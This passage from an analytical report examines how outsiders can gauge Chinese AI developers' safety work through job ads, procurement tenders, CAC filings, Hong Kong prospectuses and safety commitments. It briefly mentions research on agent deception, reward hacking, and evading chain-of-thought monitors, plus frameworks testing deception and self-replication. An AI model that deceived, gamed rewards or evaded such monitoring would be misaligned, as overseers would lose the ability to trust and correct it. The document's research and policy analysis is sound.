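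Some jobs belong in more than one category. In an advertisement in Outscal's *Model Red-teaming Analyst*, ByteDance sought someone to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, preferably with knowledge of frontier model safety. The company also warned that the work might involve exposure to hate speech, self-harm, violence and material about child safety, which content moderators usually deal with. English-language job boards also have trouble categorizing jobs. In *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, the builder of one board was unsure whether to include model security, compliance, or trust and safety.

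Having two people code the same postings is a sensible precaution, but raw agreement can flatter them when safety jobs are rare. Suppose each reader marks 5 of 100 postings as safety jobs and they agree on 94 of the 100. If they had marked postings at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 90.5:

chance agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Cohen's kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

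Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.37 is poor. In this invented example, the readers agree on only two safety jobs and disagree on six other postings.

### ByteDance's safety departments

ByteDance is a good test of these distinctions because the press reported two new safety-related departments there within about two months. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit equal in rank to Seed. It had grown out of a global data team, and its listed work was sourcing, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Anyone relying on the name alone would overestimate how much of this was safety work.

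The unit named in a posting matters too. The red-teaming analyst was to join ByteDance's "LLM Global Data Team", very probably part of the same organisation. The analyst in Outscal's *Model Safety Analyst*, whose job was to design safety evaluations and study the results, was to join the same team. Neither Lianhe Zaobao nor UDN mentions the data team among the groups moving into Seed's new safety department in October, so some of ByteDance's safety testers may still work outside that department.

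The October department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, is much more clearly connected to severe risks. ByteDance advertises for researchers to train agents that deceive less, don't exploit flaws in their reward, and check whether they have authorisation before acting. The researchers would also work with experts to test for dangerous cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and provide evidence for deployment decisions. They would monitor models' chains of thought and internal representations, and measure how hard that monitoring is to evade. The earlier Responsible AI advertisement that ScoutJobs copied asked only for research to make AI more reliable, safe and trustworthy. The new one is specific enough to suggest that its writers know the field and have a real programme in mind.

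However, the minimum qualifications are in machine learning and programming, and experience with weapons-related or cyber risks is only preferred. By comparison, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a researcher specialising in biological and chemical risks. The experts who are to work with ByteDance's researchers may supply knowledge of such risks, but the advertisement is better evidence of work on controlling agents than of work on pathogens. Controllable agents are also commercially useful, so ByteDance would have reason to hire for much of this work even if it weren't worried about catastrophe.

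ByteDance Seed also advertises its search for ten researchers on its careers page. *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, in IT Masters Mag, quotes the company as planning to hire that number initially, so more hiring may follow. According to The News International, the jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The advertisement with American pay information gives a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000. Ten people at those rates would cost between $2.5 million and $5.9 million a year before bonuses and shares. That is a modest sum for ByteDance, which would start paying it only when people start work.

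### When no safety job appears

Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* treats job postings as statements about priorities that can also reveal what companies are *not* betting on. That second claim is hard to defend for small developers. For example, finding no safety roles among DeepSeek's 47 openings from June would not be strong evidence that the company isn't betting on safety. This example is hypothetical, because Epoch published no count of safety jobs.

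If the openings were a random sample of DeepSeek's hiring, and a share *p* of that hiring was for safety, the probability of seeing no safety jobs would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁷. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the share at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/47) ≈ 6.2%

The Strategist's figures suggest that DeepSeek had about 300 employees when it announced plans to at least double every department. If it hired another 300 people, 6.2% of them would be about 19 safety staff, a substantial team for a company of that size. The 6.2% limit also assumes that the analyst recognises every safety job. If the analyst recognises only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 10%.

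The bigger weakness is the assumption of random sampling. ByteDance staffed its October department partly with transfers from existing teams, which it didn't need to advertise publicly. Gehlhaus and colleagues suggested that employers often fill senior positions through referrals, recruiters and personal networks, which would explain why nearly 80% of their postings asked for five years' experience or less. A company might well hire the head of a small safety team that way. It could therefore build a capable team while its careers page showed no safety jobs.

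Job postings can also overstate hiring. A company may leave a listing up after filling the role, keep it open to collect CVs, or cancel the role without removing the page. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that a single listing can lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

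Following the same postings over several months helps with some of this. If ByteDance's safety postings disappear and new names appear on its safety papers and model reports, it has probably hired people. If the same ten jobs are still open a year later, ByteDance may be struggling to recruit or may have lost interest in filling them. For companies that publish headcounts in a prospectus or annual report, those figures can be another check, but they rarely separate safety staff from other researchers.

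## Reading procurement records

A developer that pays an outside firm to test its models doesn't need to advertise a job. Private companies seldom have to publish such purchases, but public bodies usually do. Procurement records are therefore mostly evidence about the Chinese state, including what local regulators pay contractors to look for in AI models.

### From request to contract

One purchase can leave up to four kinds of public document, though many leave fewer.

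| Document | Usual contents | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent (采购意向公开) | Buyer, short description, rough budget and date | Whether the buyer will go ahead |
| Tender notice and its attachments | Project number, budget, specification, eligibility rules, scoring, deadlines | Who will win, and on what final terms |
| Award notice | Winner, usually the price, sometimes the losing bidders | Whether the winner delivers |
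| Contract | Parties, price, delivery terms | Whether the work was any good |

A 2025 tender from Shanghai's Xuhui District, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, illustrates the sequence. The district's industrialisation office invited bids to help local companies file their large models with regulators and to test the companies' algorithms, for at most 1.25 million yuan (about $175,000). The project number begins with Xuhui's administrative code and appears to include the date 30 September 2025, a month before the notice came out. An analyst can find later documents more reliably by searching for that number than for the title, which the buyer may shorten.

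The winner would hold at least four training sessions, advise companies at least 60 times on filing or registering models, and carry out at least 15 safety tests by August 2026. Bids closed on 14 November, two weeks after the notice. A panel of one official and two outside experts then scored them out of 100, with 20 points for price:

price score = 20 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

A firm that charged twice as much as the cheapest bidder would lose 10 points. It could earn 10 points by listing five similar projects since 2022, enough to make up for the doubled price. It could earn up to six more for staff who had advised on model filings. No points were specifically for skill in attacking models or finding dangerous capabilities.

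Under the tender's rules, the office had to publish the award within two working days of choosing a winner and sign a contract within 30 days of notifying the winner. The contractor would receive 70% of the price on signing and the rest after the office accepted the work.

A tender shows what the buyer first asked for, but the final terms can differ because the panel could change the technical requirements during negotiations. Later changes can also take precedence over the original request. A contract from Shanghai's free-trade zone, for 890,000 yuan of security testing on an information platform, lists the documents that define the work in order of precedence, with jointly signed amendments first and the buyer's original requirements sixth.

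### Sorting thousands of notices

A person can follow one purchase by hand, but finding patterns takes thousands of notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET report, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024.

They searched for Chinese keywords, then classified each candidate twice, once by the words in its title and once with a language model. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The language model check mattered because some of the title keywords, such as "data" and "server", were very broad.

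This procedure saves labour, but it misses errors that both methods make. Suppose, using invented rates, that the keywords misclassify 20% of notices and the model 10%. If the errors are independent, the two methods disagree on 26% of notices, which a person then reads. Both are wrong on another 2%, which nobody checks. That share could reach 10% if the same vague titles cause both methods to err. Reading a random sample of the notices on which the methods agree would reveal these shared errors.

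The next step is to identify the suppliers. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its own website. This reduced the number of organisations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. They also looked for other related companies by finding names that shared the first four Chinese characters. A match is a useful reason to check for a link but doesn't prove one, since Chinese organisations' names often begin with a city and an industry.

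iFlytek Digital shows where self-reported ownership falls short. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The eventual owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues kept it separate because it doesn't report being owned by the state or a research institution, while noting its continuing links to iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, more than any other company outside the state sector.

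Analysts can compare an award with what the supplier sells. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering won $5.1 million to build a big-data information system, and the institute's website advertises similar products. Business registers list a company's founding date and registered capital, the amount its shareholders have promised to invest. These sources help analysts identify a supplier and judge its size, but a supplier with suitable products may still deliver late.

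#### Who won the contracts

Most of the top contract winners were state-owned defence companies and long-standing military research institutions. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, and 25 organisations together won 23% of the total. But 243 of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts were companies that report no state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions.

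The ranking changes if one counts money instead of contracts. Among notices that gave a price, state-owned firms won $242.9 million, with an average contract of about $747,000, and nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million, with an average of about $170,000. The same records could support a headline about private companies taking over military AI as easily as one about the state sector keeping control.

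The notices can also make contracts look easier to win than they were. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, but each notice names at most three bidders. If ten firms compete and the notice lists three, the calculation leaves out seven losing bids.

Comparisons between years also need care. McFaul and colleagues lacked some notices from early 2023, so they compared May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of about 20%, although their report gives 16%. CSET's older *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* is even less suitable for measuring growth, because its 343 notices from April to November 2020 came from a different search. *Harnessed Lightning* does support the finding about suppliers, since it had already reported that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private companies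 founded after 2010.

Tracking one supplier's contracts can reveal more than an overall total. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes 14 public defence contracts for AI at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 and 2024, covering work from drone swarms to underwater drone design. McFaul and colleagues count 15, but one borderline notice could explain the difference. Repeated awards are stronger evidence of a working relationship than a single contract.

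### What the military asked for

Award notices name suppliers but often give little detail about the product. Military buyers sometimes put 某 ("a certain") in a title, as in "a certain decision-support system". Procurement requests contain more detail, so CSET studied them separately.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years, including notices of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. The report concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later work.

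In its procurement requests, the PLA sought software to forecast political unrest from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, which Probasco and colleagues connect with an effort to counter American naval strengths. One buyer wanted a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another wanted to detect deepfakes, and specified four detection models and three test datasets.

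Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by purpose because many were vague or combined several tasks. Ambiguous terms also made sorting harder. 目标 can mean a weapon's target or an object that a camera should recognise, and "algorithm" in some satellite requests might have meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers tended to include doubtful cases, so the dataset probably overstates how much of this work used AI.

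Most budgets were small and many buyers wanted results within three to six months. That suggests the PLA was buying prototypes it could try and abandon cheaply. It was probably open about sensitive projects partly to attract commercial firms that don't usually work for the military.

A request doesn't show that a system was delivered, and the two CSET datasets can't be combined to estimate how many requests succeeded. A single project may have produced a notice of intent and then a tender, and some awards never become public, so the 32% obtained by dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests isn't a success rate. To calculate one, an analyst would have to match requests to awards for individual projects.

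Outsiders also have trouble checking the examples. The original requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of the documents' sensitivity, though they invite questions about them. CSET had released its data from 2020, which let other researchers test its classifications.

Some requests named models from DeepSeek. This is good evidence that military buyers wanted to use them, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek cooperated. The company publishes its models' weights, so a contractor could install one on a military server without telling DeepSeek.

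### Combining records on censorship and surveillance

Procurement records are more informative when other sources show what happened after the purchase. For *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) combined procurement documents with corporate filings, job postings and tests of models. They concluded that the Chinese government was introducing AI throughout criminal justice, from policing to courts and prisons, and that iFlytek was a major provider of the language-model systems involved. They also found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes compliance cheaper.

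Job advertisements and model tests each revealed something different about censorship that a tender for a censorship system could not have shown. More than 100 advertisements for content reviewers indicated that automated censorship still needs people to make cultural and political judgments. A test with 200 politically sensitive images showed that Chinese models censor pictures as well as text.

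Ryan and colleagues chose areas where AI use was changing quickly, new evidence had appeared or risks to human rights had grown. They acknowledge that these areas don't represent all uses of AI in China, so their study can't show what share of state spending on AI goes to political control. It is still strong evidence that the state uses AI for that purpose.

### Tenders for AI safety tests

State bodies also buy tests of AI models. In the Xuhui purchase, the 15 tests were meant to find risks that models would spread illegal content. Even if the contractor spent its entire budget on them, it would have about 83,000 yuan ($12,000) per test, enough for a set of forbidden questions but not for much work by specialists in pathogens. The contractor would also coach companies through their filings and then test their algorithms, so it would partly be checking its own advice.

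Shanghai's branch of the CAC made a larger purchase of the same kind. In *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, it sought at least 28 safety assessments by 20 November 2026, covering online news, generative AI and apps capable of "social mobilisation". The contractor would supply tools for testing large models and at least 12 person-months of on-site staff, partly to help companies with filings. It would also have to keep inspection results confidential, so outsiders may never learn which models failed.

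Neither specification mentions chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI, or loss of control. This fits the evidence from standards that routine testing focuses on content. The national standard also gives contractors a specific pass mark, which testers looking for deception by an agent don't have. According to Ryan and colleagues, it requires developers to manually sample at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96% must pass.

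Two purchases in one city can't establish what the rest of the Chinese state buys. A wider search would include terms such as 红队 (red team), 智能体安全 (agent security) and 模型安全测评 (model safety testing), and would cover national ministries as well as cities. It could still miss important work, because CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have their own testers, and either could examine a model for dangerous capabilities without buying that service.

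The military notices contain a few purchases that resemble AI safety work. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in reinforcement learning and build an environment for verifying reinforcement learning systems. Tsinghua won one for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones. Both could make military AI more reliable, but neither appears, from its title, to involve testing whether a general-purpose model would help someone build a biological weapon. CSET's keywords included "large model", so its search could have found many tests of language models, yet neither CSET report describes a purchase aimed at severe risks from frontier models.

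Safety features can also be hard to spot within a larger purchase. Minhang, another Shanghai district, budgeted 18.47 million yuan for *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目*, a platform for running large models in government. The record lists model security controls alongside computing management, application development and several other functions. Counting the whole budget as safety spending would be wrong, and the word *anquan* doesn't specify whether those controls would stop a disobedient agent or a leak of government data.

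An analyst can infer almost nothing from finding no tender by a private developer. Suppose that 2% of the private developers that test for biological risks buy those tests through a public tender. Finding no tender would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which should lower an analyst's estimate that a developer runs such tests from 25% to only 24.6%. The 2% is invented, but the true figure is probably small, since Moonshot or DeepSeek can assign its own staff or sign a private contract.

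### Where procurement is most useful

Tenders are a much better measure of what the state wants to buy, especially when the buyer specifies quantities. In *智能算力服务采购* (2026), the information centre of Guangxi, a region in southern China, planned to spend about 72 million yuan on AI computing services. One part, capped at 41.9 million yuan, required at least 354 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). That is roughly the rated speed of 360 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run many government applications but very small for training a frontier model. An analyst can estimate this capacity from the tender alone, and the award notice should add the supplier and the price.

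A purchase of severe-risk tests could be almost as informative if the specification named the dangers and gave the regulator power to act on the results. A second tender a year later would be the best sign that such testing had become routine, because a buyer is less likely to renew a service it never received or didn't use.

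## Regulatory registers and stock-exchange filings

Developers that never issue a public tender still have to give the authorities some documents. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to file it with the CAC, and one that sells shares to the public in Hong Kong has to publish a prospectus. The CAC learns a lot about each model but publishes very little of it. A prospectus runs to hundreds of pages, but it is written for investors, who may not care how a model handles questions about pathogens.

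### Two filings with the CAC

The algorithm register is the older system. Since March 2022, companies have had ten working days from launching a service to file any recommendation algorithm in it that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Later rules extended the requirement to "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) and to companies that only supply the technology. Baidu therefore has two entries for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and one for its business products.

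For generative AI, regulators built a second and much harder procedure alongside the first, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, even though the 2023 measures seem to require the same filing again. The article is based on official documents and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

A company usually starts with the algorithm register, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial regulator test accounts so that officials, or contractors working for them, can try the model before launch. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This account draws on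 interviews from spring 2024, and the lawyers interviewed contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents.

*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, explains that the full filing procedure applies to companies that train, fine-tune or host a model themselves. An app that just calls a model already on file needs only a lighter local registration.

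### What the totals count

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications or functions had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

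| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these figures don't count models or companies. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open model for customer service needs a filing just as DeepSeek does, so it would be a serious misreading to say that China has 1,245 large models.

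The totals also leave out many public products. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in a digest that by July 2026 a CAC campaign had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products for violations. That is about nine times the number of filings and registrations at the end of June, so most of those products very probably had no entry of their own.

The public entries contain little detail. In September, when the CAC announced three new services that run on phones, etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) could report only the companies (Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun) and the product names. However, apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which lets an analyst trace a consumer product back to its developer.

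### What researchers have learned from the registers

The first careful study, the Carnegie Endowment's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), looked at the first 30 algorithms that the CAC published and found almost nothing of substance. For example, Weibo, a social media company, said that its "hot search" ranking adds search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed.

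Sheehan and Du then read the register's user manual, which anyone could download. Its screenshots showed that companies had to name every dataset used for training and its source, disclose any use of biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual gave no sign that companies had to hand over their code, although some observers had assumed they did. The blank form in the manual was more informative than 30 completed ones, but it couldn't show how thorough the self-assessments were or whether officials understood them. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

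The largest analysis, Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, covers more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Qian concluded that private companies rather than the state drive development, that leading developers are pursuing specialised models instead of converging on one path, and that local governments compete to attract AI firms. At least three-quarters of her records must come from the deep synthesis register, because the CAC's generative AI lists had fewer than 1,200 entries in total at the end of 2025.

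Her first conclusion is plausible, but the register records services, not their funding, so it wouldn't show state investment in a private company. The second is weaker because a developer that puts all its effort into one general model may need a single filing, while one with ten specialised products may need ten. Counting filings will therefore make the industry look more specialised than its spending is.

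In January 2026, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) claimed that the city had 30% of the country's filed models. Beijing has many AI companies, but it also gives applicants individual guidance. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials said this guidance had cut the average filing time to two months. Like the Xuhui tender, such help could raise a city's total without any more AI research taking place there.

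#### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether the CAC registers models or licenses them. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cited lawyers as observing that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The difference matters for severe risks because a regulator needs something like a licensing power to hold back a dangerous model.

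Z.ai stated on page 8 of its draft prospectus that its models and agents had not required any regulatory approval. That supports Zhang's reading of the law, since filing is formally different from approval. But the lawyers' account of repeated testing before launch supports Sheehan, and it is better evidence of what happened in practice. The procedure may have loosened since. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the volume of filings, and the agency now completes more than 60 a month.

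### What a listing says about severe risks

A listing shows that a public service passed a review centred on content and data. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, so the review could include questions about pathogens or cyberattacks, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

The register would not show even a developer's best safety work. Nearly every developer with a public chatbot in China will be listed, whether or not it tests if its models could help with biological weapons. A listing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely a developer is to run such tests.

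The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't see the most revealing cases. If it held a model back over an answer about a pathogen, they would see only a slow filing, just as they would if the model had given a forbidden answer about politics. One of the lawyers said that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024, the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily been refused, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

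Internal models may never appear in the registers. According to Sabio, the regime generally doesn't cover internal research or systems used only by a company's own staff. A developer could therefore use its most capable model to write code or run agents for months before the CAC had any reason to look at it, and some loss-of-control risks arise during that period.

For open-weight models, a successful filing may also describe a safer system than the one people run on their own computers. A company can meet the content rules partly with a list of blocked keywords that works outside the model, and people who download the weights don't get that list.

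### Why a prospectus carries legal weight

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Z.ai, described Z.ai's listing as the first anywhere by a developer of large AI models. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #25* welcomed the two companies' disclosures as a new way to see "AI safety narratives" inside major developers, though a prospectus is still a company's own account of itself.

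A Hong Kong prospectus is more reliable than a press release. Directors are legally responsible for its accuracy, and investors can seek compensation for losses caused by untrue statements. Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly can also be a crime. The banks that sponsor the listing must check the company's claims, and accountants report on its financial figures. A company would therefore take a much greater risk by inventing a safety laboratory in a prospectus than on its website.

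These rules protect investors, so a company has to disclose what is material to the value of its shares, which might not include a missing test for biological weapons. The rules are also strictest about facts. In its draft, MiniMax cautioned that its forward-looking statements rest on assumptions and that actual results depend on risks it doesn't control. Liao (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* that the company planned to spend about 90% of roughly HK$3.8 billion in net proceeds on research and development. That plan is therefore weaker evidence than the company's record of past spending. Z.ai planned to spend 70% of its proceeds on research and development, according to China Daily (2026). That category is also far too broad to show what either company would spend on safety.

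### What the two companies disclosed

The page numbers below refer to the draft prospectuses, which carry a warning that they are incomplete and may change. Anyone quoting the drafts should check the final versions.

MiniMax's spending figures (pages 59 and 64) are more precise than anything in its job postings.

| Period | Research and development | As a share of revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
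| 2022 | $10.6 million | no revenue | $73.7 million |
| 2023 | $70.0 million | 2,023% | $269.2 million |
| 2024 | $189.0 million | 619% | $465.2 million |
| January–September 2025 | $180.3 million | 337% | $512.0 million |

MiniMax attributed the rise in its operating expenses up to 2024 mainly to cloud services for training. Its purchases from Alibaba Cloud, the one supplier known by name, grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. A new agreement between them runs to the end of 2028, and MiniMax had to describe it because Alibaba, which held 13.66% of MiniMax's shares, counts as a connected party under the listing rules. The disclosure was meant to expose conflicts of interest, but it also gives outsiders a rare figure for spending on computing.

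An analyst can turn that figure into a rough number of chips. If renting one advanced chip cost $2 an hour, $58.4 million would pay for about 4,500 chips running continuously for nine months. At $1 an hour, it would pay for about 8,900. Both prices are invented for illustration. Some of the money probably went on storage or on serving users, and MiniMax may also have rented chips from other suppliers.

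The statements on safety are much less specific. On page 62, MiniMax says competition pushes leading developers to invest in "alignment and safety features", among other things. On pages 63 and 64, it warns that people could misuse its models, that users might generate illegal or obscene content, and that it cannot control what users do. It mentions ethical harm, but the only harm it defines is "competitive harm", meaning damage to its own ability to compete. The passage does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

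Almost any AI company, careful or careless, could have published much the same passage. Companies include risk factors partly to protect themselves, since an investor who was warned about a problem will find it harder to sue over it. Their lawyers therefore list every general risk they can think of.

MiniMax's risk factor on copyright (pages 60 and 61) is specific. It names Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery as plaintiffs, gives the date of their complaint, and includes a worst-case estimate of $75 million, based on about 500 works at $150,000 each. If a later report described a safety incident in that much detail, or a launch that the company delayed because of a test result, it would be strong evidence about the company's conduct. Hong Kong's exchange keeps listed companies' filings online, so analysts can compare the risk factors from year to year. Listed companies must also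 report annually on environmental, social and governance matters, and those reports would be a natural place for statements about safety governance.

The 2025 revenue figures for MiniMax and Z.ai show how much of each business the CAC's filing is likely to cover, though they provide little information about safety. The filing covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue from international markets. Z.ai earned only 9.8% abroad, but most of its revenue came from models running on customers' own infrastructure. If only those customers' staff use the models, the CAC may never review the installations, and Z.ai may have little ability to monitor them for misuse.

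### Checking a filing against a model card

Z.ai wrote on page 5 of its prospectus that its GLM-4.5 model scored 63.2 across twelve benchmarks in July 2025 and ranked third in the world. It attributed the ranking to Frost & Sullivan, its industry consultant. The model card, which Z.ai published with the model's weights, gives the same score, number of benchmarks and rank, but attributes them to Z.ai's own evaluation. Frost & Sullivan was therefore very probably repeating Z.ai's figures, so the prospectus doesn't independently confirm the model card.

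The twelve benchmarks cover reasoning, coding and tool use. None of them measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so the ranking does not measure safety, even if it is accurate.

The two documents also agree that GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters. But on page 3 of the draft, Z.ai wrote that its platform supports models of 1.5 billion to 230 billion parameters, which would exclude its own flagship. The 230 billion limit may apply only to some kinds of deployment, or it may be out of date. Legal review makes false claims less likely, but some imprecise figures still get through.

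### Developers that file little

Z.ai may soon publish more. *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* (Wu and Singh) reported that the company also intends to sell shares in Shanghai. The exchange there normally publishes its questions to applicants and their replies, which can be more revealing than a prospectus because the company doesn't choose the questions.

Most other leading developers have no comparable filings. DeepSeek, backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, is private, as are Moonshot and ByteDance. Alibaba and Tencent are listed, but their accounts cover shopping, games, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI models. At the base pay ByteDance advertises, a ten-person safety team would cost 1% to 3% of what MiniMax spent on research in 2024. MiniMax could include that cost in its research budget without mentioning the team, and the same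 cost would be far too small to notice in Alibaba's accounts.

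## What developers disclose about their own safety work

DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other leading developers publish a good deal about their models, although no stock exchange requires DeepSeek or Moonshot to do so. A new model usually comes with a model card, which briefly describes the model and its scores, and often with a longer technical report. These are the most direct public accounts of developers' safety work, and each company decides what to include in them.

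### Commitments, frameworks, descriptions and results

Outsiders can check only some of what a company publishes about safety, but press reports tend to group it all together. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the developer publishes | Example | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will test our models before release" | That the company signed, and whether any document it promised appeared on time |
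| Risk-management framework | A list of dangerous capabilities, with a threshold for each and the action to take there | Whether later releases come with the tests and decisions the framework calls for |
| Description of training or testing | "We red-teamed the model and trained it to refuse harmful requests" | Almost nothing |
| Result for a named model | "Model X complied with 4% of 500 harmful requests" | The figure itself, if the questions and the model are both available |

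DeepSeek has published a document on how it builds and trains its models. According to Arab48 (2026), in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, DeepSeek writes there that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, is developing internal systems to manage risk, and uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values. It also admits that its models may give false information and that it can't guarantee to prevent this. The document describes DeepSeek's safety work in general terms, so readers can't tell from it how many tests the company ran or how many models it tested.

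A result is much easier to challenge. If a developer reports 4% on a public set of questions and an evaluator who downloads the weights gets 20%, the developer needs to explain the difference.

### What companies have promised

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance close to CAICT. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. A later version, presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added promises on frontier risks and international cooperation.

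Colville doubts that the signatories had severe risks in mind. Even if they did, outsiders can check very little of what they committed to. For example, a "safety team" could be three people in the compliance department. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing a safety framework, so it is never clear that a company without one has failed to comply.

Z.ai had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which did set a deadline. Companies that joined at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) notes that Z.ai told investors in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to sign. An independent tracker found that by the deadline Z.ai had given no evidence of implementing any of the commitments' five main areas. The Seoul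 text was therefore more useful to outsiders than the Chinese one, because they could see that Z.ai hadn't kept to it.

Little had changed ten months later, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the December 2025 edition of its safety index. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and graded all three D or D-minus overall. Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risks. No company in the index did better than a C+. The reviewers also thought that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and its voluntary standards, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

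Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each type of risk. If a model crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment more tightly. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development. To decide whether a model has crossed either line, assessors consider the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make that harm possible.

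The laboratory then applied the framework to a range of recent models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and other risks. It concluded that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Outsiders can now check whether the laboratory publishes similar results for each new model of its own, and what it does when one crosses a line. Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't agreed to follow the framework.

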